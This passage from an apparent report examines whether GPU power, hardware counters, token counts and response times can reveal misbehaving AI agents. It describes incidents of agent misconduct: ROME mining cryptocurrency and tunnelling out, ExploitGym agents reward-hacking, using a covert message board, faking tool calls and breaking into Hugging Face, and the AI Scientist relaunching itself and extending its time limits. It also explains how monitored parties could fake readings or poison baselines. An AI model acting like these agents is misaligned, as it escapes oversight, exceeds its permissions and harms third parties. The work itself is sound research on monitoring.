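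Power and utilisation alone would not distinguish the workload standing in for inference from the one standing in for mining, but the inference workload sent out about 15 times as much data. Copying data off the chip took less power than idling, so an alarm triggered by high power would miss an agent that was copying a model's parameters.

These numbers are only illustrative. The training stand-in only multiplied matrices. The "miner" ran the same multiplication program and did no mining, so it is hard to explain why it drew a quarter as much power and registered no utilisation.

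### Recognising training

Rahman and Tajdari collected far more data, from 1,404 runs on nine GPU models ranging from a laptop chip to NVIDIA's B200. Of these runs, 867 were training, 352 were inference and 185 were other work, including 36 of cryptomining. In nearly half of the training runs, they disguised what the chip was doing.

They divided the readings into overlapping 30-second windows and calculated 166 features for each, such as the average power, its variation and how regularly it repeated. A random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees, then classified each window by whether the chip was training a model. It was right for 98.2 per cent of windows, with a recall of 98.9 per cent and a false-positive rate of 3.06 per cent. Five-second windows worked almost as well. These rates are per window, so a long job gives the classifier many chances to raise a false alarm.

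The forest had to distinguish training from everything else, so it was right to label mining "not training", and the 98.2 per cent figure does not show how well it would detect mining. Rahman and Tajdari also describe a two-stage version that first separates AI work from other work, which could flag mining on a server meant only for AI.

The classifier worked well on new hardware if it had been trained on a variety of chips. When it was trained on eight GPU models, it was at least 99.4 per cent accurate on the ninth. When it was trained on a single consumer GPU model, its accuracy on data-centre GPUs was often below 50 per cent. The experiments used at most eight GPUs at a time and did not test a server handling many users at once, which is how companies usually run large AI models.

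Gargiulo and Kulp recorded 930 five-second traces from their H200. They ran 17 open models with 4 to 21 billion parameters, each in inference and three kinds of training, plus 25 non-AI workloads such as sorting numbers. Their random forest used 30 features, most of which describe how the signal divides between slow and fast fluctuations. It sorted traces into training, inference and non-AI work with 97 per cent accuracy on models it had not seen before. A classifier that always answered "training" would have been right 55 per cent of the time.

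Accuracy stayed at 92 per cent or higher even when the researchers discarded more than 99 per cent of the readings, so the very fast sampling mattered little. A bigger limitation is that the inference traces cover the processing of prompts but not the generation of answers. The non-AI workloads also included no cryptomining.

Rahman and Tajdari's classifier detected an average of 92.2 per cent of deliberately disguised training of a kind it had not seen, but only 43 per cent in the hardest case. In Gargiulo and Kulp's hardest case for such training, the detection rate fell to between 48 and 88 per cent, but it was at least 98 per cent with an added rule.

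### Comparing the work with a declaration

A classifier of this kind needs examples of the work it should catch. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) avoids this requirement by asking the operator to declare in advance what a chip will do. A verifier records examples of the declared work, and the detector flags anything that does not resemble them.

The detector, an isolation forest, repeatedly splits the recorded data at random and counts how many splits it takes to separate one five-second window from the rest. Unusual windows take fewer splits and get higher scores. Kimpson set the threshold so that 95 per cent of windows in a separate set of declared recordings scored below it. An alarm starts when three of five consecutive windows score above the threshold.

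In Kimpson's experiment, the declared work on one H200 was idling, processing prompts and generating tokens with a 168-million-parameter model. On the test day, Kimpson inserted 192 episodes of undeclared training, lasting from 5 seconds to 4 minutes, into periods of declared inference. Kimpson excluded four episodes that the recording had cut short. The detector caught the other 188, with a median delay of 3 seconds. In 47 of those cases, an alarm was already active when the episode began.

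The detector raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work, but the chip was idle for more than eight of those hours and generated tokens for less than half an hour. There were no false alarms during token generation, but Kimpson calculates that the true rate then could still be as high as about six an hour. The experiment also did not test how well the method works on a server that handles many models and changing demand, which would have much more to declare.

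An alarm here means that the chip is doing undeclared work, which may or may not be training. Hidden training, open training and non-AI calculations all received similar scores. The detector stayed in alarm for 99.8 per cent of the time that the chip ran undeclared non-AI work, while a classifier built to detect training raised no alarm. The broader alarm helps an operator who is worried about cryptocurrency mining as well as training, but the operator then has to find out what the work was, and it may be an engineer's forgotten test.

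Incomplete recordings caused two kinds of failure. When Kimpson left idling out of all the recordings, the detector signalled an alarm for 99.97 per cent of the time the chip was idle, so anyone would have noticed the mistake. When Kimpson left idling out of the examples but still used it to set the threshold, its high scores raised the threshold from 0.629 to 0.786. The detector then missed all 188 training episodes but raised no false alarms, so it seemed to be working perfectly.

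A verifier can check for this kind of failure by running a known training job and confirming that the detector flags it. The working detector flagged every window of such a test, and the faulty one flagged 0.17 per cent. The reference recordings should also cover several days. A detector with a reference from a single session flagged 11 per cent of the rest of that session and 29 per cent of the same declared work on other days.

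Gargiulo and Kulp's two published classifiers were also tested on Kimpson's recordings. One mislabelled every window of prompt reading as training, while the other mislabelled only 2.4 per cent. The test was demanding because the recordings differed from the original ones in sampling rate and workload. Still, it shows that 97 per cent accuracy on unseen models does not guarantee similar accuracy in a new setting.

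### Checking that a program ran as intended

GPU software runs as a sequence of kernels, small programs that each carry out one step, such as one layer of a neural network. *ShadowScope* (Almusaddar, Williams and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that checks whether someone has tampered with that sequence. The system first records performance counters during trusted runs. Later it compares each kernel with its own reference recording, using markers added at the start and end of the kernel to align the two. A segment matches if its correlation with the reference is above 0.8, and the system flags a kernel after four mismatches in a row.

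The comparison worked well against four kinds of attack.

| Attack | Average detection rate | Average false-positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| Redirecting a kernel to malicious code | 96% | 9% |
| Skipping layers of a neural network | 95% | 2% |
| Corrupting memory by repeated access | 100% | 4% |
| Slowing other programs down | 100% | 4% |

Very short kernels caused the most false alarms. A sorting program's kernels finished so quickly that the counters gave fewer than 20 readings for each, and the program's false-positive rate was 25 per cent. Almusaddar and colleagues propose a faster monitor inside the GPU, but have tested it only in simulation. The neural networks they used were small image classifiers, whose layers run in a fixed order.

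This check is more detailed than testing whether a chip is training, because it can reveal a single missing step. But it still tests the program and not the meaning of its output. A language model normally runs the same kernels to write a false sentence as a true one of the same length, so a false sentence would not count as tampering.

### The kind of computation and its purpose

*Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) treats classifying a workload and verifying its details as separate problems. Verifying details, such as whether the training data included dangerous material, requires other techniques.

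In the payments example, suppose the company has declared that its server will run only inference. The table shows what hardware measurements might reveal about the nine extra hours. Its entries are extrapolated from the studies above, none of which monitored an AI agent that had started such work by itself.

| What the agent did | Kind of computation | Would it differ from the declared work? |
|---|---|---|
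| Trained another model | Training | Yes |
| Mined cryptocurrency | Non-AI | Yes |
| Ran a second copy of itself | Inference | Probably only in total hours |
| Wrote a false report about the bug | Inference | No |

This kind of monitoring is therefore best suited to detecting an undeclared training run or mining job. Even then, the measurements would not show why the agent diverted the compute. A second copy of the agent is harder to detect because it does the same kind of work as the first.

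None of these studies shows that hardware measurements can separate an honest answer from a deceptive one of equal length. When physical signals have revealed something about a model's output, they have sometimes done so through its length. *A Footprint-Sensitive Cross-GPU Timing Channel Through the Shared Host Memory Subsystem* (2026) describes how one program can estimate the length of another's output from the timing of memory traffic. The program can also recognise refusals, but only if they are shorter than the model's normal answers. In *Energon* (2025), Chaudhuri, Shukla and colleagues inferred details of a transformer's structure, such as its layers and attention heads, from GPU power and temperature, but that structure is the same whatever the model writes.

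However, hardware measurements can sometimes reveal the content a chip is processing. *SLAC* (2026) reports recovering text from two small language models, with up to 94.8 and 88.9 per cent accuracy, by observing a memory cache that the processor and GPU share on an Apple chip. Observing the cache gives much more detail than a power reading.

*PolicySniff* (Fu, Shao and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to detecting a difference in a model's intended behaviour. The researchers gave an agent one of two rules: carry out important actions directly, or ask for approval first. The GPU processed the rule before measurement began, and the task text was identical in both cases. A second program on the same GPU timed its own calculations while the agent worked. The researchers used those timings to identify the rule with 94.17 per cent balanced accuracy (the average of the accuracies for the two rules)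 in their main test. They were right about 89 per cent of the time even on tasks where both rules led to the same decision.

The signal came from a mixture-of-experts model. Each new token draws on the earlier rule through attention, so the rule influences which experts the router selects. The software ran each selected expert separately, which made the selection visible in the timing. Two answers of equal length can therefore leave different traces on some systems.

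Using this method to detect deception would be much harder. Fu and colleagues knew the task and both possible rules, and had recorded the model following each rule on it. An operator who suspects a hidden aim has no recording of the model pursuing it. The agent also shared the GPU only with the timing program, which roughly tripled the agent's median response time, from 2.5 to 7.5 seconds. Software that combines the experts' work into a fixed sequence of kernels would remove the separate pieces that made the selection visible.

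### Who controls the measurements

Rahman and Tajdari point out that their results hold only if the counter readings are genuine. They consider two parties that might have something to hide. A customer who rents GPUs controls the programs that run on them, but not the host system through which the cloud provider reads the counters. A company that owns its GPUs controls all the software, so it could send a regulator false readings.

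If the payments agent has ordinary permissions on a rented machine, it should be unable to change what the provider reads. If it has administrator rights on the server that collects the counters, it might be able to stop the monitoring program or edit its records. Operators should therefore collect evidence about an agent where the agent has no write access.

A reading that the monitored party can alter is weaker evidence, especially when it looks normal. Suppose a trusted monitor raises an alarm in 95 per cent of cases of misuse and 5 per cent of harmless cases. A normal reading then divides the odds of misuse by 0.95/0.05, or 19. Now suppose a misbehaving system could make the reading look normal half the time. Normal readings would occur in 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.05, or 52.5 per cent, of misuse cases, and each would divide the odds by only 0.95/0.525, or about 1.8. An alarm would weaken less as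 evidence, multiplying the odds by 9.5 instead of 19.

Cryptography can make readings harder to fake. O'Gara and colleagues describe chips that sign their measurements with a private key, so that a verifier with the matching public key can confirm which chip the measurements came from. A signature does not show that the meter inside the chip measured correctly, so the meter needs protection from tampering too. Benda and colleagues propose a separate monitoring layer attached to the AI chip, but they took their measurements with NVIDIA's ordinary software.

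An outside probe bypasses the chip's software. In a simple check, Rahman and Tajdari compared the power one GPU reported with readings from a smart plug at the wall. For ordinary workloads, wall power rose by 0.97 watts for each extra watt the GPU reported, although individual readings typically differed from this trend by 38 watts. An agent that exists only as software would find it hard to interfere with a plug or a current probe, but someone has to install and guard the device. Gargiulo and Kulp expect a regulator would probably need to be on site continuously.

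The baseline needs the same protection, because even genuine readings from a tamper-proof probe are of little use if the monitored party could influence the baseline. In Kimpson's method, the verifier records the baseline while the operator runs the declared work. When Kimpson mixed training into those recordings, the detector learned to accept hidden training and again gave no sign that anything was wrong.

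## Has unusual compute use ever exposed a misbehaving AI?

The experimental agent ROME began mining cryptocurrency without any instruction to do so, and was discovered through its network traffic rather than by hardware monitors. Hardware monitors can recognise mining when a researcher starts it for a test.

### The agent that mined cryptocurrency

ROME is an open model based on Alibaba's Qwen3. Its developers, a joint team linked to Alibaba, describe the incident in *Let It Flow* (2025). They were training ROME by reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts a task, a scorer rates the attempt, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. ROME worked in sandboxes, which are closed-off computing environments where it could run commands and use software. Network rules were supposed to limit what each sandbox could reach.

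Alibaba Cloud's firewall, which checks network traffic against security rules, reported a burst of violations from the training servers. Some were attempts to reach machines on the internal network, and others looked like cryptocurrency mining traffic. The team says it was first alerted by these security reports, not by training curves, which track how a model's learning progresses.

The developers first suspected an ordinary security problem, such as a misconfigured network rule or an outside intruder. But the violations recurred at irregular intervals across several training runs. They then compared the firewall alert times with system telemetry and records of the model's actions. The suspicious traffic coincided with episodes in which ROME was using tools and running code, and the logs showed that ROME had started the commands responsible.

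In the case that struck the team most, ROME opened a reverse SSH tunnel to an outside address. Because the machine inside the firewall starts this kind of connection, blocking incoming connections does not prevent it, and someone outside can then send commands back through it. ROME also used GPUs meant for training to mine cryptocurrency, which took compute away from training and raised costs. Neither activity was requested in the task prompts or needed to complete the tasks.

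The mining must have used compute, but the team does not mention any alarm about GPU use or spending. Its description of the training system suggests that such an alarm might not have easily detected the mining, because normal GPU use varies so widely. Demand for GPUs peaks when the model starts a new batch of attempts, then drops while a few slow attempts finish, which can leave many chips underused. The system also moves GPUs back and forth between running the model and updating it.

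For example, a cluster of 100 GPUs might be busy 60 per cent of the time on average, with normal swings between 30 and 95 per cent. A miner that kept five of them fully busy would raise the average to only 62 per cent, so an operator watching the average would see nothing odd. A monitor that classified the work on each chip would be more likely to detect the miner.

### Gaps in the ROME account

The evidence for this incident is the developers' own reading of their logs. Their account does not give the date, the number of GPUs involved, how long the mining lasted or whether it earned anything. They write that they analysed unsafe behaviour statistically across the logs, but they give no counts of mining episodes or tunnels. They also do not explain how code running in a sandbox got access to the GPUs.

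The matching times are good evidence that ROME's commands produced the traffic, but weaker evidence about why ROME issued them. The team calls the behaviour an instrumental side effect of reinforcement learning, meaning that ROME did these things to achieve some other goal. That would fit Omohundro's argument about resources, but the account does not describe ROME using any proceeds or planning to.

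A more mundane possibility is that files in the training tasks caused the incident, even if the task prompts did not. The team built many tasks from public code repositories, which can contain malicious packages or hidden instructions. The team knew about this risk, because it later planted malicious files in tasks to train ROME to resist them, but its account does not address whether something similar caused the original incident.

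### The attack on Hugging Face

A much larger case came to light in July 2026, when AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI published a technical report on it in August. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, based its outside account, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), on six days at OpenAI's premises and about 1,300 transcripts of agent runs. METR did not examine how OpenAI detected the attack, so the account of the detection comes only from OpenAI.

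The agents were working on ExploitGym, an 898-task test of hacking ability. In each task, an agent has to use a specified flaw to break into a program and retrieve a secret string called a flag. The agents were supposed to be isolated from each other and from the internet, but they all installed software from the same package store, Artifactory, and some discovered they could leave messages there in directory names.

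METR found that about 1,200 agents used this message board between 8 and 13 July, sending more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. Around 95 per cent of the attacking agents were copies of an unreleased research model that OpenAI had trained to be persistent, and the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol.

The attack grew out of reward hacking. Many of the agents had tasks that were impossible to complete in the intended way. They worked out how to calculate the flags without breaking into anything, but believed that a scorer would read their transcripts and reject flags obtained this way. So hundreds of agents looked for ways to fool the scorer, and hoped to learn how it worked from files at Hugging Face. OpenAI had not set up this check, so the calculated flags would have passed.

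### Warnings before and after

OpenAI had several earlier signs of trouble. Around 26 May, an internal team saw an agent using an earlier message board and agents reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June, a security tool detected a port sweep, in which a program tries many network entry points to see which respond. Responders traced it to an ExploitGym run and found that agents were using Artifactory as a message board, but on-call staff advised that the run did not have to stop. Agents had gained administrator access to Artifactory the day before.

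Late on 4 July, Artifactory stopped working under sustained load from the agents. The next day, investigators found that agents had taken administrator-level control of it. OpenAI took the service offline, rebuilt it, blocked the flaw the agents had used and restarted its cyber evaluations on 7 July. Agents were on the public internet again shortly after midnight UTC on 8 July.

This outage is the closest thing to a compute signal in the incident. Heavy use of a shared service led people to discover a compromise six days before the attack on Hugging Face began. But they noticed because the service failed, and no monitor had compared the agents' activity with a baseline and raised an alarm. A popular software update might have overloaded the service in the same way. OpenAI's timeline contains no alarm about tokens, GPU use or spending.

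Hugging Face noticed the attack before OpenAI did. According to its *Security incident disclosure* (16 July 2026), Hugging Face uses a language model to sort through its security telemetry, and a combination of signals revealed the break-in. The company locked the agents out on 13 July, about two days after they first extracted data from its servers. The disclosure does not mention unusual compute use, and Hugging Face did not yet know whose agents were responsible.

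OpenAI's decisive alert, on 19 July, was about unusual requests involving Artifactory's accounts and permissions. Investigators then found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files. On 20 July, Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of those credentials while responding to a break-in to its own systems.

Axios, in *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), reported that OpenAI missed or failed to act on several signs. OpenAI accepts that some of these could have led to an earlier response, and writes that the leaders in charge of incident response did not understand the significance of the message board in early July. The restart on 7 July resembles the hasty restarts that Bostrom warned about.

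### Would the agents' compute use have stood out?

A total token count would probably not have identified the attackers. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents and given some of them enough budget to run for days. Most of the transcripts METR reviewed were very long, often many millions of tokens. An honest agent stuck on an impossible task could also have used its entire budget.

After the incident, OpenAI found that agents with a higher reasoning setting were more likely to use the message board, and that the chance of joining could rise with the number of reasoning tokens. OpenAI suggests that the longer an agent works, the more chances it has to probe its sandbox and find the board. These findings support limiting budgets, but they do not show that the agents that joined used more tokens than others with the same task and budget.

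The difficulty of the task was also a strong clue. No model had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks in OpenAI's tests, and 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board came from those 198. The remaining 7 per cent came from the other 700 tasks. The relative chance that the agents discussed an unsolved task was therefore about

(0.93/198) ÷ (0.07/700) ≈ 47

An unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to come up on the board as any other task. OpenAI could have known which tasks were unsolved without measuring any compute. But many agents with unsolved tasks must not have used the board. If OpenAI had spread 20,000 agents evenly over all 898 tasks, about 4,400 would have had an unsolved one, nearly four times the number that used the board. An alarm for long, fruitless work would also have flagged many agents that never used the board.

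Activity inside Artifactory looks more useful. OpenAI started with an empty cache on 6 July. When it copied one part of the cache on 20 July, that part contained about 20 million files and directories, so agents and ordinary users had added about 1.4 million entries a day to it. Over a million of the 20 million were messages or pieces of files that agents had sent each other. From an initial inspection, METR estimated that less than 5 per cent of the rest looked like normal use.

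An operator could count new directories without reading them. More than two days before the attack, 53 agents posted 1,188 messages in the main message board's first three hours. Whether a directory count would have raised an alarm then depends on how many directories legitimate work creates. The count would also have measured activity on only one service, and someone would have had to think of monitoring it.

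The time each action took might have provided another clue. Some agents learned to fake their tool calls, so that the transcript showed one command while the computer ran another. METR found clear evidence of this in at least 96 transcripts, about 7 per cent, though all the cases it saw were small tests. In one, the transcript showed a command that should have printed a word and then paused, but a different word came back immediately. A record of how long the command took would also have exposed the fake.

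The transcripts did not include times for individual actions. OpenAI told METR that it could not reconstruct them with the time and compute available, so METR estimated them. METR's published report also omits some figures, including agents' budgets, because OpenAI considered them commercially sensitive. Outsiders therefore have little ability to test whether the attackers' compute use was unusual.

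### A program that restarted itself

An older case had a more obvious effect on compute. *The AI Scientist* (Lu et al., 2024), from the Japanese company Sakana AI and several universities, describes a system that thinks of machine-learning experiments, writes and runs the code, and drafts a paper on the results. During one run, the system wrote code that launched itself again, and the number of processes grew out of control until someone had to intervene. In another run, it saved a copy of a model after every training step, which took up nearly a terabyte of storage.

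Sometimes the system's experiments ran over the time limit, and it tried to edit the code to extend the limit instead of making the experiments faster. This is a clearer example of getting around a restriction than the relaunching, which may have been an ordinary programming mistake. But the edit was visible in the code, and its only purpose seems to have been to let the experiment finish.

Lu and colleagues do not say what first drew their attention to any of this. If someone noticed the growing number of processes, the relaunching run would be an example of a compute signal exposing unwanted behaviour by an AI system, though not of one exposing deception. A simple cap on processes would have contained the run.

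### How early were the signals?

The delay in the table is the time from the first signal until the operator knew what had happened. The compute entries are inferences except where the developers reported an effect.

| Incident | Behaviour | Probable effect on compute | First signal | Delay before understanding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROME, date unknown | Mining, tunnel to an outside address, probing of the internal network | Extra GPU use, amount unknown | Firewall alert | Unknown |
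| Takeover of Artifactory, June 2026 | Agents gained administrator access and exchanged messages | Heavy load on Artifactory; effect on tokens unknown | Port-sweep alert on 27 June | About 8 days |
| Attack on Hugging Face, July 2026 | About 700 agents joined a break-in | Unknown, because agents already had large budgets | At Hugging Face, a combination of security signals; at OpenAI, unusual account requests | About 1 day at OpenAI; unknown at Hugging Face |
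| AI Scientist relaunching itself, 2024 | Code started new copies of the system | Rapid growth in processes | Unknown | Unknown |
| AI Scientist and its time limits, 2024 | Tried to extend the limits | Longer runs if it succeeded | Unknown | Unknown |

A signal is early if it comes before the harm. The lead time is

lead time = time of harm − time of signal

and it is useful only if it is longer than the time the operator needs to understand the signal and stop the system. Agents first extracted internal data from Hugging Face at 04:38 UTC on 11 July. Measured against that moment, the port-sweep alert had a lead time of about 14 days and the outage about 6 days. The alert on 19 July came more than 8 days too late.

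Whether a signal counts as early also depends on which harm the operator cares about. The port-sweep alert came two weeks before the harm to Hugging Face but a day after the harm to Artifactory. An alert that is too late for one harm may still help to limit the next. After the alert on 19 July, responders took about five and a half hours to begin stopping the runs. During that time, agents read 956 stored secrets, such as passwords and keys, and gained full control of one of OpenAI's cloud machines.

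The firewall alert in the ROME case probably did not give early warning of the mining, since miner-like traffic helped trigger it. It could have given early warning of later violations, but these continued while the team was still looking for the cause. There is not enough information to calculate a lead time for the AI Scientist.

OpenAI claims that its current chain-of-thought monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the attack on Hugging Face. However, the company expanded this monitoring after the incident and by then knew what to look for, so the claim is not a fair test of how well the monitoring would detect something new. Still, no one has made as specific a claim for a compute alarm in this case. OpenAI also plans to add sensors for "workload anomalies", which might include unusual GPU use, but its report does not specify what they would measure.

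### Why published cases are a biased sample

None of these accounts describes an alarm about tokens, GPU use or cost coming first. That is only weak evidence against compute monitoring, because it is unclear from the accounts whether anyone had set up such an alarm. Security teams have used firewalls and intrusion detectors for decades, so it is unsurprising that these tools detected the agents.

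An incident becomes public only if someone notices it, traces it to an AI system and publishes it. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that METR has documented 44 incidents in which agents acted against their users' intentions, escaped from test environments or faked results. Nobody knows how many similar cases went unnoticed.

Existing alarms also determine which kinds of behaviour seem common. In a hypothetical set of 100 incidents, agents attack a network in 20 and quietly waste their own GPU time in 80. If operators notice 90 per cent of the attacks and 5 per cent of the cases of waste, they find 18 attacks and 4 cases of waste. Anyone studying those 22 cases would conclude that about four in five incidents involve attacks, although the true figure is one in five.

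Compute alarms that work may never be reported publicly. If a spending limit stops a runaway agent after ten minutes, the company will probably treat the incident as a software bug or a billing problem. ROME's developers also assumed an ordinary explanation at first, and they might have kept it if the violations had not returned.

Decisions about what to publish add a further bias. The break-in at Hugging Face became public because the company announced it, four days before OpenAI realised that its own agents were involved. When an agent misuses its developer's GPUs, there may be no outside victim to announce it. The ROME team described its incident in a section on training data, to explain why it had added safety examples. METR writes that, while preparing its report, it was aware that the result could discourage other companies from inviting outside investigators.

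## What else makes compute use rise and fall?

Even an honest AI agent rarely uses the same number of tokens when it does the same task twice. Bai, Huang and colleagues (2026) measured this in *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?* by running eight models four times each on every problem in SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software problems. The highest token count of the four runs was typically about twice the lowest, and in extreme cases thirty times.

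Smékal (2026), *Can your AI agent be cheaper?*, ran one model, Kimi K3, 2,700 times on five of the same problems. The cost of identical runs typically had a geometric standard deviation of 1.34, so about two-thirds of them cost between 0.75 and 1.34 times the usual amount. *Does Code Cleanliness Affect Coding Agents?* (2026) reports that, among ten identical runs, the highest input-token count was typically about 2.5 times the lowest.

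These results agree well. If the logarithms of compute use are normally distributed with Smékal's spread, the largest of four runs should use about 1.8 times as much compute as the smallest, and the largest of ten about 2.5 times as much. With that spread, a job would almost never use ten times the usual amount by chance. But the thirtyfold differences show that extreme runs are more common than this distribution implies.

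### The task, the prompt and the settings

Token use also varies greatly between tasks. In Bai and colleagues' data, the problem that used the most tokens took about 7 million more than the one that used the fewest. Experts' estimates of how long a problem would take a person were only a weak guide to token use (a Kendall's tau of 0.32, where 0 is no relationship and 1 is perfect agreement). Of the problems rated at under 15 minutes, 6.7 per cent used more tokens than the average problem rated at over an hour.

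Models also used more tokens on problems that all of them failed than on problems that all of them solved. The difference was under half a million tokens for GPT-5 but about 2 million for Kimi-K2. Bai and colleagues suggest that models cannot reliably detect when they can't solve a task, so they keep trying.

Long prompts use more compute because an agent's model re-reads the whole conversation at every call. According to *TokenCast* (Ouyang, Yue and colleagues, 2026), if one part of a job adds g tokens to the context and n calls follow, those calls read n × g extra tokens. An agent that opens a 5,000-token log file with 40 calls still to go therefore adds 200,000 input tokens to the job. But a short prompt can raise compute use too. When Smékal cut a full task description to a brief account of what the user wanted, the cost rose by 29.7 per cent on average and by 115 per cent on one problem.

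A change of language can have a larger effect. Some languages need up to 13 times as many tokens as English in models built mainly for English, according to research cited in *Time Will Tell* (Zhang, Saileshwar and Lie, 2024). Zhang and colleagues also found that models asked to classify a text and explain their choice often write longer explanations for one label than for another. Honest answers can differ in length just because they reach different conclusions.

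Many reasoning models have an effort setting that controls how much they think. In Smékal's experiment, the average cost of a run rose from $0.117 at low effort to $0.561 at the maximum. *On the Token Value Inequality in Efficient Reasoning* (2026) reports that a small Qwen model averaged 1,943 tokens with its thinking switched off and 8,728 with it switched on.

If a request does not specify an effort level, the model uses a default, which varies by model. *The Price of Thinking* (Moon, 2026) found that the default was medium for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 models and high for Claude Fable 5. The documentation for Claude Sonnet 5 also gives high as the default, yet explicitly requesting high effort cost about 15 per cent more than leaving the setting out. This estimate is imprecise, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of roughly 3 to 28 per cent, but it suggests that operators should record even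 configuration changes that should have no effect.

Changing the model can shift the baseline for compute use. On the same problems, Kimi-K2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 used on average over 1.5 million more tokens than GPT-5.

Retries and loops account for some of the runs that use the most compute. Bai and colleagues found that an agent's higher-compute attempts at a problem involved more repeated viewing and editing of the same files. In *The Reasoning Tax* (2026), a version of Grok 4.20 without reasoning wrote 870,000 output tokens on one benchmark, while the reasoning version wrote 48,000. The researchers left this pair out of their averages because they suspected a fault, such as endless repetition or a missed signal to stop.

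Cost can also change while the tokens stay the same. Providers cache text that a model has already processed and charge much less when the model reads it again. In Smékal's runs, 96.3 per cent of input tokens came from the cache. Output made up 2.7 per cent of all tokens but 51.1 per cent of the bill, and uncached input accounted for another 13.4 per cent of the bill. These figures imply that the same tokens would have cost about four times as much without the cache. A software update that puts the current time at the start of every prompt could cause such a jump in cost, because caches usually work only when the beginning of the text is unchanged.

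The table converts these effects into multiples so that they are easier to compare.

| Cause | Size of the change | What changes |
|---|---|---|
| Repeating the same job (Bai and colleagues) | About 2×, at most 30× | Tokens |
| Giving a much briefer task description (Smékal) | 1.3× on average, 2.2× on one problem | Cost |
| Raising effort from low to maximum (Smékal) | 4.8× | Cost |
| Switching thinking on (*On the Token Value Inequality in Efficient Reasoning*) | 4.5× | Tokens |
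| Changing language (Zhang and colleagues) | Up to 13× | Tokens |
| Suspected endless loop (*The Reasoning Tax*) | 18× | Output tokens |
| Losing the cache (calculated from Smékal) | About 4× | Cost only |
| Varying server load (Zhang and colleagues) | More than 2× | Time per token only |

In the experiment by Morales and colleagues, prompted lies took between 1.1 and 3 times as many reasoning tokens as truthful answers. Several ordinary causes can have a larger effect.

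### Attacks from outside

Some unusual compute use is harmful but does not come from a misaligned model. A thief who steals a company's API key, the code that lets a program use a model, can run up a large bill while the model does what it is asked. *Cryptomining can be a lucrative post-compromise activity in cloud environments* (Fadilpašić, July 2026) reported that attackers were hijacking AI gateways to mine cryptocurrency. A gateway passes a company's requests to AI models, in this case through Amazon's Bedrock service. This mining could look much like ROME's on a cloud bill, although people started it.

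Attackers can also write inputs that make a model use more compute, like the chain of deceptive links in the *LumiMAS* tests. They could presumably get a similar result by hiding text in a web page that contains distracting puzzles like those Gema and colleagues used.

An operator would want an alarm in all these cases, but they should not count as detections of deception or goal drift. Telling them apart requires evidence beyond the compute data. For example, requests from an unfamiliar address may point to a stolen key, while evidence of a malicious input is more likely to be in the text the agent read.

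### How hard tasks can make deception look expensive

Harder tasks, like longer runs, can raise both token use and the rate of deception, so high token use and deception can appear together even if deceiving takes no extra computation.

Suppose an agent does 500 hard tasks and 500 easy ones. A hard task takes 4,000 tokens, and the agent answers deceptively 20 per cent of the time. An easy task takes 500 tokens, and the agent answers deceptively 2 per cent of the time. Deception itself adds no tokens.

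| | Deceptive answers | Honest answers | Tokens per answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard tasks | 100 | 400 | 4,000 |
| Easy tasks | 10 | 490 | 500 |

The averages are:

Deceptive: (100 × 4,000 + 10 × 500) ÷ 110 ≈ 3,680 tokens

Honest: (400 × 4,000 + 490 × 500) ÷ 890 ≈ 2,070 tokens

Deceptive and honest answers both take 4,000 tokens on hard tasks and 500 on easy ones, so token count indicates only how hard the task was. A detector based on it would have an AUROC of 0.5 within each level of difficulty. Across all tasks its AUROC would be about 0.73, because a larger share of the deceptive answers are on hard tasks, which makes them nearly 80 per cent longer on average.

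Morales and colleagues avoided this problem by using matched questions, but an operator who compares past cases of deception with the rest of the log could still run into it.

### When time stands in for tokens

Someone who cannot see the token count may have to estimate it from how long an answer takes. This works well on a machine that serves one request at a time. Morales and colleagues found a rank correlation between response time and reasoning tokens of 0.97 for Gemma and above 0.99 for Qwen, which both ran locally. The correlation was 0.78 for GPT-OSS, which they used through a hosting company.

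Zhang and colleagues found a similar contrast in 2024. Response time and output tokens had correlations of at least 0.987 for local models but only 0.37 for GPT-4o, which they used through OpenAI's public service. These are Pearson correlations, which measure how closely points follow a straight line, so they are not exactly comparable with the figures from Morales and colleagues. At 0.37, a straight-line fit to the token count explains about 14 per cent of the variation in response time.

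Excluding outliers, network delay varied by about 30 per cent, while GPT-4o's time per token varied by more than a factor of two. Zhang and colleagues attribute most of the variation to server load, and suspect that optimizations such as speculative decoding also contribute.

Noise of this kind makes a difference in tokens harder to see. If the noise is unrelated to honesty, it shrinks d, the standardized gap between lies and truthful answers, roughly in proportion to the correlation r between time and tokens:

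d(time) ≈ r × d(tokens)

With σ at 0.6, the earlier estimate for GPT-OSS was a d of 1.19 and an AUROC of 0.80. With a correlation of 0.78, d falls to about 0.93 and the AUROC to 0.74. With a correlation of 0.37, the AUROC would be about 0.62.

Measuring the server's speed at the same time can partly correct for this. Zhang and colleagues, who were trying to infer private information from response times, sent test requests every minute and took the median of five measurements. On one of their five test days, this correction raised their success rate by 6 per cent.

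Even a company that runs its own servers may struggle to explain a change in its telemetry. Scheinert, Becker and colleagues (*Beyond Microservices*, 2026) introduced faults into a system that served language models on eight GPUs, then tested 24 methods for finding the source. Twenty of the methods used only metrics, such as response times and GPU use, and worked for some types of fault but not others. Methods that combined several kinds of data were the most accurate.

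### Baselines go out of date

Developers keep changing how long their models reason. *Correct, Concise and Complete* (2026) describes training that makes a model less likely to keep checking an answer it has already found. Training on harder problems may have the opposite effect. An operator who rents a model may see that its token use has changed without seeing why.

Suppose the payments agent's alarms are still set at 20,000 and 60,000 tokens when an update cuts the token use of every job by 30 per cent. The average honest fix falls from 40,000 to 28,000 tokens, and the standard deviation from 10,000 to 7,000. The low alarm now flags about 13 per cent of honest fixes, up from 2.3 per cent. A job that uses twice the new average, 56,000 tokens, sets off neither alarm.

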